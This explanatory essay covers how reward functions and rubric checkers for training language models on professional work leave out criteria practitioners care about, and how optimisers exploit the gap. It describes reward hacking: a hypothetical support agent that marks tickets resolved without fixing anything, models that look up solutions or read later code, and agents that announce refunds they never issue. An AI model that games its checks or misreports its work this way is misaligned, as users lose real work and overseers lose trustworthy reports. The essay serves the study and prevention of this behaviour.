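# Reward functions written without practitioners: how optimisers exploit the gap between a checker and good work

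## Reward functions for professional work, and who writes them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting the program so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more frequent. Researchers developed the method largely on games and robots. AI companies now apply it on a large scale to language models. They started with mathematics and programming problems and increasingly use the tasks of paid occupations, such as fixing software, answering customers, filling in spreadsheets and drafting contracts.

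A reward function is the rule that turns an attempt at a task into a number. The checker applies that rule, and may be a test suite, a timer, a formula or another language model with a list of criteria. For professional work, the people who write reward functions and checkers have often never done the job. A practitioner, someone who does the work for a living, would look at details that they did not think to measure. Those details can get worse while training raises the score.

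### From a prompt to an updated model

A language model produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt leads to different answers on different runs. Reinforcement learning relies on this variation. The model is the policy, a rule for choosing outputs or actions, and the procedure that changes it is the optimiser.

CoreCraft, a simulated online shop for computer parts, illustrates the whole loop. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, used it to train GLM 4.6, a language model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 customer-support tasks. The model made 16 attempts at each task, each in a separate copy of the shop, where it could call up to 23 tools to search orders, process returns or test whether parts fit together. When an attempt ended, a second language model compared the final response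 with criteria that domain experts had written for that task, and the share of criteria met became the reward. The optimiser used these rewards to update the model, which then made the next attempts.

The method of updating, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task with one another. If a group holds $G$ attempts and attempt $i$ receives reward $r_i$, its advantage in the simplest version is

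$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,$$

its reward minus the group's average. (Common versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.) The update raises the probability of the steps in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one. It does this for the whole attempt, useful steps and useless ones alike.

If every attempt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the trade for the research organisation Epoch AI early in 2026, report that several wanted a model to succeed at a task at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. The formula also means that the optimiser receives no information about an attempt except its reward. An answer that a practitioner would throw out has the same advantage as one she would sign if the checker gives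 both the same reward.

In CoreCraft a single pass through the training tasks raised the share of unseen tasks on which GLM 4.6 met every criterion from 25.37% to 36.76%. Rubrics of the same make did both the training and the testing, so this figure alone cannot tell whether a customer would be better off. More persuasive is the rise from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail part of τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark from other developers. (Surge AI, where Mehta and colleagues work, is in the business of building such environments, and has an interest in the result.)

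### What the checker looks at

For programming tasks, the checker is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that run the new code and compare its behaviour with what the test's author expected. A bug fix earns a reward if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests that passed before still do. When a question has one right answer, such as a company's growth rate over five years, the checker can compare the model's answer with a stored reference. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits such fixed checks with making training stable at scale, because they are harder to exploit than the neural reward models developers used earlier. But stable training is little evidence of how much of the work the checks cover. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a set of unit tests even though some make better engineering trade-offs than others, and the tests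 cannot rank them.

When a model acts inside a software system, a checker can inspect the system's final state, such as whether a refund is in the database or a file exists. *CARE* (2026) describes a simulation for customer-service agents that works this way. Each case starts from fixed facts. The agent, a simulated customer and a simulated business then interact, and the verdict is based on what happened. Some cases come in pairs that differ only in what a lookup returns, which exposes an agent that gives the same stock answer to every report of a missing order. Inspecting the state also catches an agent that announces a refund but never issues it, which a checker that reads only the closing message could miss.

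Much professional work cannot be checked by running a test, matching a single right answer or looking up a database entry. For such work, developers use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one task. A grader, usually a language model, judges whether each criterion is met. The idea comes from the grading of students. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call these yes-or-no rubrics "atomic" and those that score several dimensions of quality separately "analytic". A holistic judgement rates the whole piece of work without a rubric.

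With $n$ criteria, where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 if the work meets it and 0 if not, the rubric score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i m_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

Mehta and colleagues weighted every criterion equally, so $R$ is the share of criteria met. Some rubrics also assign negative weights to errors. The usual convention is to leave these weights out of the denominator, so that a faultless answer still scores 1.

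Suppose a customer asks whether the parts in a planned computer will work together, and the power supply is too weak for the graphics card. An invented rubric gives 5 points for naming that fault, 3 for recommending a stronger power supply and 2 for stating the new total price. Four attempts might come out like this:

| Attempt | Names the fault (5) | Recommends a replacement (3) | States the new total (2) | $R$ | Advantage |
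|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| B | no | yes | yes | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| D | no | no | yes | 0.2 | −0.4 |

With equal weights, A and B would tie at two thirds. The weights 5, 3 and 2 reflect someone's opinion that the diagnosis matters more than the sum. Suppose the power supply in answer C is too long for the customer's case. A person who builds computers would check this at once, but the rubric has no criterion for it, so C keeps its perfect score and the update makes answers like C more likely.

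True quality is how good the work is by the standard of competent practitioners and the people who rely on it. Training raises a proxy reward, a number that stands in for true quality. Designers commonly use a proxy even when the true measure is available. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that a true measure is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and hard to learn from. Designers therefore replace it with a reward that responds to partial progress, which they typically find by ad hoc trial and error.

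### Who writes the checkers

An industry has developed around this work, and most of it operates in private. Barber and Denain spoke to nine people and received written answers from nine more, at start-ups that build training environments, leading AI companies and newer laboratories. Here, an environment is the simulated setting in which the model acts, and a task is a prompt together with its grader.

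The sellers include specialist start-ups and older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human labels. One founder said the suppliers' advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a laboratory can hire. The two trades are merging. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported one such deal in July. AI companies also write tasks in-house, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Makers of business software are natural partners because they know the quirks of their own products.

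Most interviewees who discussed price said a single task costs $200 to $2,000, though an especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply a price by four or five. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the cost of the computation used to train on a task. It assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text) at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per training run. Five runs per task bring the total to $2,400. Mechanize concludes that skimping on tasks is a false economy. It sells tasks, and the 500,000 tokens are an extrapolation a year ahead, but the estimate does make the two costs comparable.

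Mathematics and programming came first because their answers are easy to check. Barber and Denain heard that the growth is in office workflows, such as filing expense reports, building pivot tables, making slides from a brief and updating customer records. One founder expected these to "explode" during 2026 because laboratories look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable. An expense report is quantifiable in that a program can compare its fields with a reference, but an accountant might still reject a report that passes this check.

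When asked what makes a good task, the interviewees consistently put robustness against reward hacking first. One researcher said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." A founder added that a robust grader takes many rounds of revision. The examples are mostly of models that look up a solution or read a later version of the code they are supposed to repair. An engineer who has never done the work in question can find and close these loopholes in the set-up by reading what the model did. A criterion that nobody thought of is harder to notice this way, because an attempt that doesn't meet it can look entirely in order.

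One founder said that for writing tasks, "Domain knowledge and expert level prompting is more important than ML skills". But someone can have one of these abilities without the other. Another interviewee thought that a heavy user of AI coding tools might know better than an AI researcher what current models fail at. Such a person can write a task of the right difficulty without knowing what good work looks like in insurance or law.

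Hiring practitioners is the obvious answer, and a founder told Barber and Denain that finding them "isn't that hard" but that managing them and controlling quality is. A laboratory researcher worried about how to keep contractors motivated and make sure they weren't simply handing the job to a language model. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, describes a tighter market, with demand at three to four times what Mercor can supply, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report in Dagens PS on what doctors and lawyers earn by training AI. He has reason to call his product scarce, but he does advertise high rates of $110 to $250 an hour for physicians. At those rates, the whole price of a $200 task would buy less than two hours of a physician's time, even if the seller had no other costs.

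Working conditions matter too. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while the project's workforce tripled. This is one worker's account, but an expert who is short of time is likely to write down the first criteria that come to mind, and those may be much the same as an outsider's.

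None of this shows how many checkers were written by practitioners. The claim that outsiders often write them rests on the accounts of people who have read the checkers, including Auriel Wright, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models. Wright's *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job* calls this one of the most common failures at AI laboratories and gives the example of a contract rubric that checks little beyond whether the expected sections are present.

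### A ticket marked "resolved"

Customer support provides a simple example of the gap. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Wright (2026) imagines a support agent that receives a positive reward when a ticket's status changes from "open" to "resolved". This is a final-state checker that reads a single field. The field looks like a sensible choice because, in a well-run department, most resolved tickets belong to customers whose problem is gone.

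In Wright's example, an agent makes three attempts at one ticket. In the first, it finds a billing error, corrects it and marks the ticket resolved. In the second, it marks the ticket resolved without doing any work. In the third, it investigates, finds that it needs a document from the customer, and properly leaves the ticket open. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0, so the update reinforces the first two attempts equally and makes the third less likely. Repairs sometimes fail, while marking the ticket resolved without a repair always earns the reward, so over many rounds the agent learns to skip the repair. Wright based this illustration on years of reading such attempts and has no measurements to support it, but each step follows from the update rule.

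This is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while true quality stagnates or falls. The agent need not intend to cheat. Reward hacking can result from a checker error or an omitted criterion. A checker error occurs when the checker credits work with meeting a criterion it does not meet, or rejects work that meets it. An omitted criterion matters to true quality, but the reward function does not measure it. The fault in the support example was an omitted criterion, because the checker correctly read that the ticket was marked resolved. Reading the status field more accurately would not have helped.

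Five kinds of work are useful to examine closely because their checkers have so little in common. Language models with rubrics grade medical and scientific answers, and automated tests grade software patches. A timer rewards programs for GPUs, the processors on which most AI models run. A scoring formula rewards drug candidates, and a weighted sum of measurements rewards driving policies, which need not be language models. A language model can misread a medical answer, which makes grading errors hard to separate from omissions in the rubric. A driving simulator's weighted sum requires no such interpretation, so if a car drives badly but scores well, the fault lies in the terms and weights that somebody chose. Each field also has people whose judgement can be compared with the score: physicians and scientists, software maintainers, performance engineers, medicinal chemists and many ordinary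 drivers.

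## What people outside a profession leave out

Auriel Wright uses two rubrics for a language model that drafts contracts to show that an engineer and a lawyer notice different things in the same contract. The first is the kind an engineer might write after an afternoon of searching the web. It requires that the contract exists, has the expected sections, is formatted correctly, is not empty and has a word count within a set range. The second, which Wright ascribes to a senior partner with 15 years of contract work, requires that the indemnification clause limits liability appropriately, the governing law matches the jurisdiction, the payment terms are unambiguous, the force majeure clause (which excuses the parties when outside events prevent performance) covers realistic scenarios, and the non-compete clause is enforceable in the relevant state.

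The engineer's rubric checks only the sections, format and word count, so a blank template of the right length would earn full marks, as would a contract that chose the law of the wrong state.

This is the opinion of someone who works on training models, not a study. The second rubric is also an illustration, and a lawyer might object to its first line because an indemnity obliges one party to cover the other's losses, while contracts usually cap liability in a separate clause. Wright adds that a first-year associate and a senior partner would score the same contract very differently, so a law degree alone does not qualify someone to write the criteria.

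### Criteria that practitioners wrote

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), compiled for Scale AI, a supplier of training data, contains 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria written by 182 professionals. The legal contributors all had a law degree, and those in finance had a master's degree, the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote questions that they or their colleagues would care about, or that clients bring to them, and then a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria for each answer. For each criterion, the writer chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight between −10 and 10. A second expert reviewed and edited each task.

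One finance question concerns a bank's liquidity coverage ratio, which divides the assets it can quickly turn into cash by the cash it would lose over 30 days of stress. The user asks how to keep the ratio above the legal minimum without forced sales, after government bonds have lost value and lenders want more collateral. An outsider with a textbook could have written the criterion that gives 10 points for stating the formula. Other criteria draw on knowledge of the job, such as one that gives 7 points for using prearranged borrowing in the right order, with same-day credit first and overnight or one-week loans only if the bank still needs them. Akyürek and colleagues also give an example of a criterion that deducts points for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code where it is irrelevant to the question, though someone who doesn't know the section would take the citation as a sign of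 learning.

Some of the experts' criteria still resemble the engineer's. An answer to the bank's question earns 10 points for including at least three numerical early-warning triggers, whether or not the thresholds suit the bank. Akyürek and colleagues wanted every criterion to be a yes-or-no question that most readers would answer the same way, which favours things a reader can count.

Independent experts reviewed the finished criteria and accepted 93.9% of them as accurate, well constructed and relevant. This is good evidence about the listed criteria, but the experts marked them one at a time, so the figure does not measure how much the lists left out.

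*ProfBench* (2025) covers 80 tasks, divided equally among PhD-level chemistry and physics and MBA-level finance and consulting. It contains 7,347 human-written response-criterion pairs. Its developers say such collections tend to be small because each task takes a long time and people like physics PhDs with industry experience are hard to recruit.

### Form before substance

A person who cannot judge a document's content can still see its layout. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects the criteria people write. They recruited five registered dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had been clients of a dietitian or had received help from a tutor. Each participant wrote criteria for a language model's answers to three requests in their field. They first saw only the request, then added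 or revised criteria after reading three answers. Five language models went through the same two steps.

The table shows the average number of criteria on a few themes, as Szymanski and colleagues counted them. The first number in each cell is for criteria written before reading the answers, and the second for those added or revised afterwards.

| Theme | Practitioners | Clients | Language models |
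|---|---|---|---|
| Visual formatting, nutrition | 0 / 1.4 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| Visual formatting, mathematics | 0 / 1.8 | 1.0 / 1.6 | 0 / 0.8 |
| Safety of a diet | 1.2 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 | 1.2 / 0.2 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions, nutrition | 2.6 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Dietary information | 5.0 / 4.2 | 5.4 / 2.4 | 10.0 / 6.4 |

The clients asked for good layout from the start, while the practitioners did not mention it until they saw answers. No client wrote a criterion about whether a diet was safe. Clients wrote as much as dietitians about dietary information, but they wanted different things. For a question about breakfast cereal, one client wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A dietitian wanted cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values for fibre and protein. An answer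 that recommended a very sugary cereal could satisfy the client's criterion by stating how much sugar was in it.

These averages are rough because each group had only five people in each field. The outsiders were also clients rather than engineers. Clients rely on the work, so some of what they asked for, such as food within their budget, is part of true quality.

### Why form looks like a safe measure

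An outsider who judges human work by its form will often be right. A lawyer who knows which clauses a contract needs usually also knows what to put in them, and one who numbers the clauses properly has probably checked the definitions too. People rely on such signs because checking the substance is slow and takes training. This plausibly explains why a sensible engineer might choose these criteria, though it is not a measured effect. The signs work as long as producing the form takes much the same skill as producing the substance, but a language model can produce headings, technical vocabulary and a confident tone whether or not the content is sound.

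Answer length is a simple example of what people outside a profession leave out. Akyürek and colleagues found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the finance tasks, though its answers were much shorter.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, looked for cases in which appearance misleads. They took 1,147 pairs of answers with recorded human preferences from existing collections. They favoured pairs in which the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, had better formatting or sounded more confident, and also kept pairs with complicated instructions or faulty reasoning. When the language model DeepSeek-v3.2 judged these pairs without a rubric, it picked the answer that people preferred 38.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Because Zhang and colleagues selected the pairs this way, the result doesn't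 show how often such judges go wrong in general. But a judge that does worse than guessing must be responding to something that misleads it, most likely surface appearance.

### Failures are harder to list than contents

A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, and an absence criterion penalises an error or an unwanted feature. Presence criteria are easier for an outsider to write. For example, any template shows what a contract should contain, but a contract can fail in any number of ways, and most people learn them by seeing contracts fail.

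Even practitioners list failures by example. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, a dietitian with 17 years' experience first wrote that weight-loss advice should not include specific diets such as the ketogenic diet or intermittent fasting. After reading an answer that recommended other diets, she added the paleo diet and carb cycling to her list. A checker that applied only her first list, literally, might have accepted that answer.

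*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) prints a rubric that physicians wrote for a harder case, in which a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Five of the 14 criteria are absence criteria. One deducts 10 points for recommending measures such as the McRoberts manoeuvre, in which helpers press the mother's thighs back against her abdomen to free the baby's shoulders. The physicians explain that a woman in labour cannot do this to herself. An outsider who looked up obstructed shoulders would find the manoeuvre described as a standard treatment, and might well reward an answer for mentioning it.

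The physicians' list also has faults. One criterion gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in a prolonged labour, and another deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

### Knowing more than one can write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for skill that people cannot fully put into words. A driving instructor, for example, may brake before she can say what alarmed her. With practice, decisions that once took thought become habits, and experts tend to skip them when asked to describe their work. Researchers developed cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews and observations, largely to recover the steps and decisions that experts leave out.

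People change their criteria as they read and grade outputs. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift, and Szymanski and colleagues later observed it too. After reading the answers, one teacher added that a hint should stop at the first step, and a dietitian added that the term "glycemic index" should not appear. Teachers know that a hint can give too much away, but this teacher wrote it down only after seeing hints that did. Language models given the same answers instead added criteria asking for a step-by-step breakdown of what to do next and an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index.

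Reading answers can also lead people astray. Szymanski and colleagues found that practitioners, clients and models all added criteria that described features already present in the answers. When one answer began by stating whether a product was a good choice, a dietitian made this a requirement. On some themes people wrote fewer criteria the second time, and Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the answers may have narrowed their attention. (Someone who has already asked for follow-up questions has less reason to ask again, though.)

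Criteria do not always drift once experts use the system. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that worked with teaching specialists to write criteria for a chatbot. The team made no major structural changes to the criteria after the specialists had used the chatbot, although it recorded several usability problems.

Experts can also disagree about whether an answer meets a written criterion. Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts apply the same criteria to the same answers. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.589, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

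A practitioner's list is therefore incomplete too, but she can recognise a bad answer that satisfies every item on it, whereas an outsider may see nothing wrong.

### Rubrics that language models write

Practitioners are expensive, so developers often have a language model write the rubric. Models can draw on a lot of text about every profession, but much of what practitioners know is never written down.

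Zhang and colleagues measured how much it matters who writes the rubric. For each task, two annotators independently wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Seven language models then judged each pair of answers with no rubric, with a rubric the model had written itself, and with the human one. For four of the seven, the table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model picked the answer that people preferred.

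| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

All seven judges scored 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human rubric than with their own. The judge and the answers stayed the same, so the difference came from the criteria. Extra computation did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when it sampled 4 rubrics and 46.8% when it sampled 32. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two criteria drawn at random from the human rubrics.

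Zhang and colleagues also matched the generated criteria against the human ones individually. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. The method that recovered the most started from general criteria that people had selected.

One instruction in the collection asks for generic Java code to translate database queries from SQL to MongoDB "to handle all the cases". This is unrealistic, and the human rubric requires an answer to say so and to define which queries it supports. The model's rubric instead required a specific software library and programming pattern that the user had not requested. With that rubric, the judge accepted an answer that claimed to handle everything but provided only a partial converter, and rejected one that stated its limits. Another user asks how much 120,000 in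 savings will grow to after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric rewards correct arithmetic on an assumed one.

These results compare people with machines, which is not quite the same as comparing practitioners with outsiders. Most of the tasks are general chat, programming and scientific reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also picked pairs that are hard for automated judges, which probably widens the gap between people and machines.

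Dhole's comparison is closer to professional work because physicians wrote the reference rubrics, which come from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. Dhole told Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, to act as a physician and write a rubric for each conversation. At a similarity threshold of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model missed 56.4% of the physicians' criteria, and 55.7% of its own criteria matched none of theirs. When the model first saw physicians' rubrics for similar questions, it missed 41.2%, but its rubrics were more repetitive. An unmatched criterion may still be good, since a second physician would also write a somewhat different list.

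In the case of the woman in labour, the model working without examples wrote sensible but general criteria, such as listing danger signs and recommending a transfer. It left out the physicians' instructions on what to do if she bled heavily or the umbilical cord came out before the baby.

Its rubric also contains a mistake that any practitioner or engineer could have caught by trying it on a good answer. Five criteria describe good behaviour but carry negative points, for instance −5 for "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". Dhole used the usual convention, with only the positive points in the denominator, so an answer that did everything right would meet all ten criteria and score

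$$R = \frac{(5+4+3+2+3) - (5+4+3+3+2)}{5+4+3+2+3} = \frac{17-17}{17} = 0.$$

Across 300 conversations, physician-written answers averaged −0.035 on rubrics that the model wrote without examples and 0.366 on rubrics that the physicians wrote. Reversed signs would help explain such a large difference, but Dhole's averages do not show how common they were.

### Specialists who misdesign rewards

Writing a reward function takes knowledge of the work and of how training will use the numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested the second kind of knowledge in people who should have had it (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023). They recruited 30 people at four US research universities who had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course covering it in depth. The group included one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students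 and 7 advanced undergraduates.

Each participant had an hour to train an agent in a game on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise expresses the aim exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added other rewards to guide the agent.

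Booth and colleagues computed the best possible policy under each participant's rewards. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions led to the intended behaviour. Only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners, so 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward function that failed to express the task.

This happened mainly because participants rated how good each situation was and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for neither. Most of these numbers look reasonable as ratings of a single moment. But an agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 at most steps and avoids the walk back from the food while hungry and thirsty, when it would receive −1 a step. The best policy under these rewards is to keep drinking and never eat. In all, 83% of participants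 reasoned this way at some point, and 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate.

Booth and colleagues also found a problem with trial and error. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layout, 15 had tried another that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The participants were mostly students working under time pressure on an artificial game, so the percentages may not carry over to a company's engineers. But professional work is rarely as simple as this game, which had a known aim and only four numbers to set.

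*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) reports a more encouraging result about people without AI expertise, though on a different question. It compares two ways of telling a machine what to do. A goal lists facts that should be true at the end, and a reward specification gives points for taking an action while some fact holds. In the main test, 15 people watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a machine stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger, then tried to specify the behaviour in both ways. Their rewards were correct 46.67% of the time and their goals 17.78%. Many participants included intermediate facts in the goal, such as the robot holding the suitcase, even though it had put the suitcase down by the end of the video.

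The difference between goals and rewards mostly disappeared in two follow-up studies. In the first, five people watched videos that highlighted facts as they changed, and they got 73.33% of goals and 66.67% of rewards right. In the second, 15 people gave points only for facts, not for actions, and they got 66.67% of both right. Rani and colleagues conclude that people without AI expertise can specify rewards about as well as goals, but they call their findings preliminary.

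The researchers did not compare these people with specialists. Both main experiments had a success rate of 47%, but the match is a coincidence, since the tasks and the tests of correctness were different. The participants also saw the desired behaviour on video before specifying it, so the experiment did not test whether they knew what good work looks like.

Rani and colleagues found that people more often specified too much than too little, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The interface listed the six or seven facts that could matter in each scenario, and participants only had to choose among them. Someone writing a contract rubric has to come up with the list themselves, and it helps to have seen contracts go wrong.

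## How an optimiser exploits what was left out

A missing criterion does harm only when someone trains a model on the score. The harm builds up over many updates, and a single update on the contract task shows how it starts.

### One update on the contract task

Suppose a model writes four drafts of the same contract. The checker scores them on the engineer's rubric, whose five equally weighted criteria cover little beyond sections, formatting and length. Only one draft is legally sound, and it loses a fifth of the points because one clause lacks a heading.

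The version of GRPO in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides each draft's distance from the group average $\mu$ by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's scores:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Here the average is 0.85 and the standard deviation about 0.166.

| Draft | Legally sound | Score | Distance from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
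| Template with the names filled in | no | 1.0 | +0.15 | +0.90 |
| Contract under the wrong state's law | no | 1.0 | +0.15 | +0.90 |
| Draft that is too short and lacks a section | no | 0.6 | −0.25 | −1.51 |
| Sound contract with one heading missing | yes | 0.8 | −0.05 | −0.30 |

The update makes the template and the contract under the wrong law more likely, and the sound contract less likely. The sound contract's well-drafted indemnity clause becomes less likely along with the clause that has no heading. Suppose a toy policy can produce only these four drafts, each with probability 25%. Suppose also that the update adds a quarter of each draft's advantage to the logarithm of its probability, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The two drafts with full marks rise to about 30% each, and the sound one falls to 22.5%.

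Later updates can penalise the sound draft more heavily. As short drafts become rare, a group might contain three drafts that score 1.0 and the sound one at 0.8. The average is then 0.95, the standard deviation is 0.087, and the sound draft's advantage drops from −0.30 to −1.73. It would also be −1.73 if the heading were worth a hundredth of the points instead of a fifth, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this side effect of GRPO, in which the spread is small and the advantages are large when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong.

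None of the four drafts has to be an attempt to fool the checker. The template scores well because templates have headings.

If the sound contract had all its headings, it would score 1.0 and receive the same positive advantage as the template, so the update would not favour one over the other. Leaving legal quality out of the checker therefore doesn't by itself cause training to raise or lower it. Quality declines steadily only if the things the checker rewards compete with the things it omits, or at least tend to occur without them.

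### Competition for limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled the effects of such competition in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, and a person values all of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so increasing any attribute leaves less room for the others. The person can name only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and a machine keeps changing the world to raise a proxy reward that depends only on those $J$.

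If the machine settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, and get a higher proxy reward, so the state would not be final.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The table follows an invented path through this example, in which the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero.

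| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises at first because the system starts with little revenue and engagement and a lot of the other two. Someone who watched only this part of the run would think the proxy was good. After that, the trade-off steadily worsens. Over the last 0.14-point gain in proxy reward, utility fell by 1.86 points.

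The floor at zero limits the damage here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that utility eventually falls below any given level, whatever the optimisation method, if two conditions hold. First, at least one unmeasured attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for any level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility must form a compact set, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, if utility and cost are both sums over the attributes, each attribute brings ever less benefit for its cost as it grows, and the cost of a further unit never approaches zero.

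This seems to apply only partly to a model that drafts contracts. A draft has limited length, so standard sections can crowd out terms that fit the deal. But a heading takes only a few words, and a model that starts far from the limits of its ability can improve in both form and substance for a while. The two should compete more for space when a rubric rewards many separate items that must all fit in the answer.

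The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached much the same conclusion about paid workers in 1991. If an employer can measure only some parts of a job, a bonus for those parts draws effort away from the rest, so a fixed wage can be the better contract.

Even a proxy that covers every attribute people value can be catastrophic under some conditions, according to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A rubric could likewise list the right things and combine them badly.

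Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are more optimistic when a person can replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the machine wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between replacements, utility rises as long as the person always names the attributes that, in the current state, add the most utility for the resources they use. The person must be able to tell what the current drafts lack, which an outsider may be unable to do.

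### When a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can be raised with no risk at all. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average under the true reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ for what it earns under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

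$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, a change from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy reward and makes the work worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot can exploit it, because cleaning the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns nothing, though the owner would prefer those two. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms has a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward. Roughly, an omission is harmless if the combined value of everything left out is no greater than the value of any single thing included.

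The engineer's contract rubric falls far short of this standard. It would meet the standard only if everything it omits, including the liability limits, governing law and payment terms, mattered no more in total than the word count.

The standard is stricter still for policies that act at random, as language models do, because they can give up a little of what the proxy measures for a lot of what it leaves out. With the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom, a robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 from both the proxy and the true reward. Another robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. It earns 0.9 from the proxy but 1.9 from the true reward, so the pair is hackable after all.

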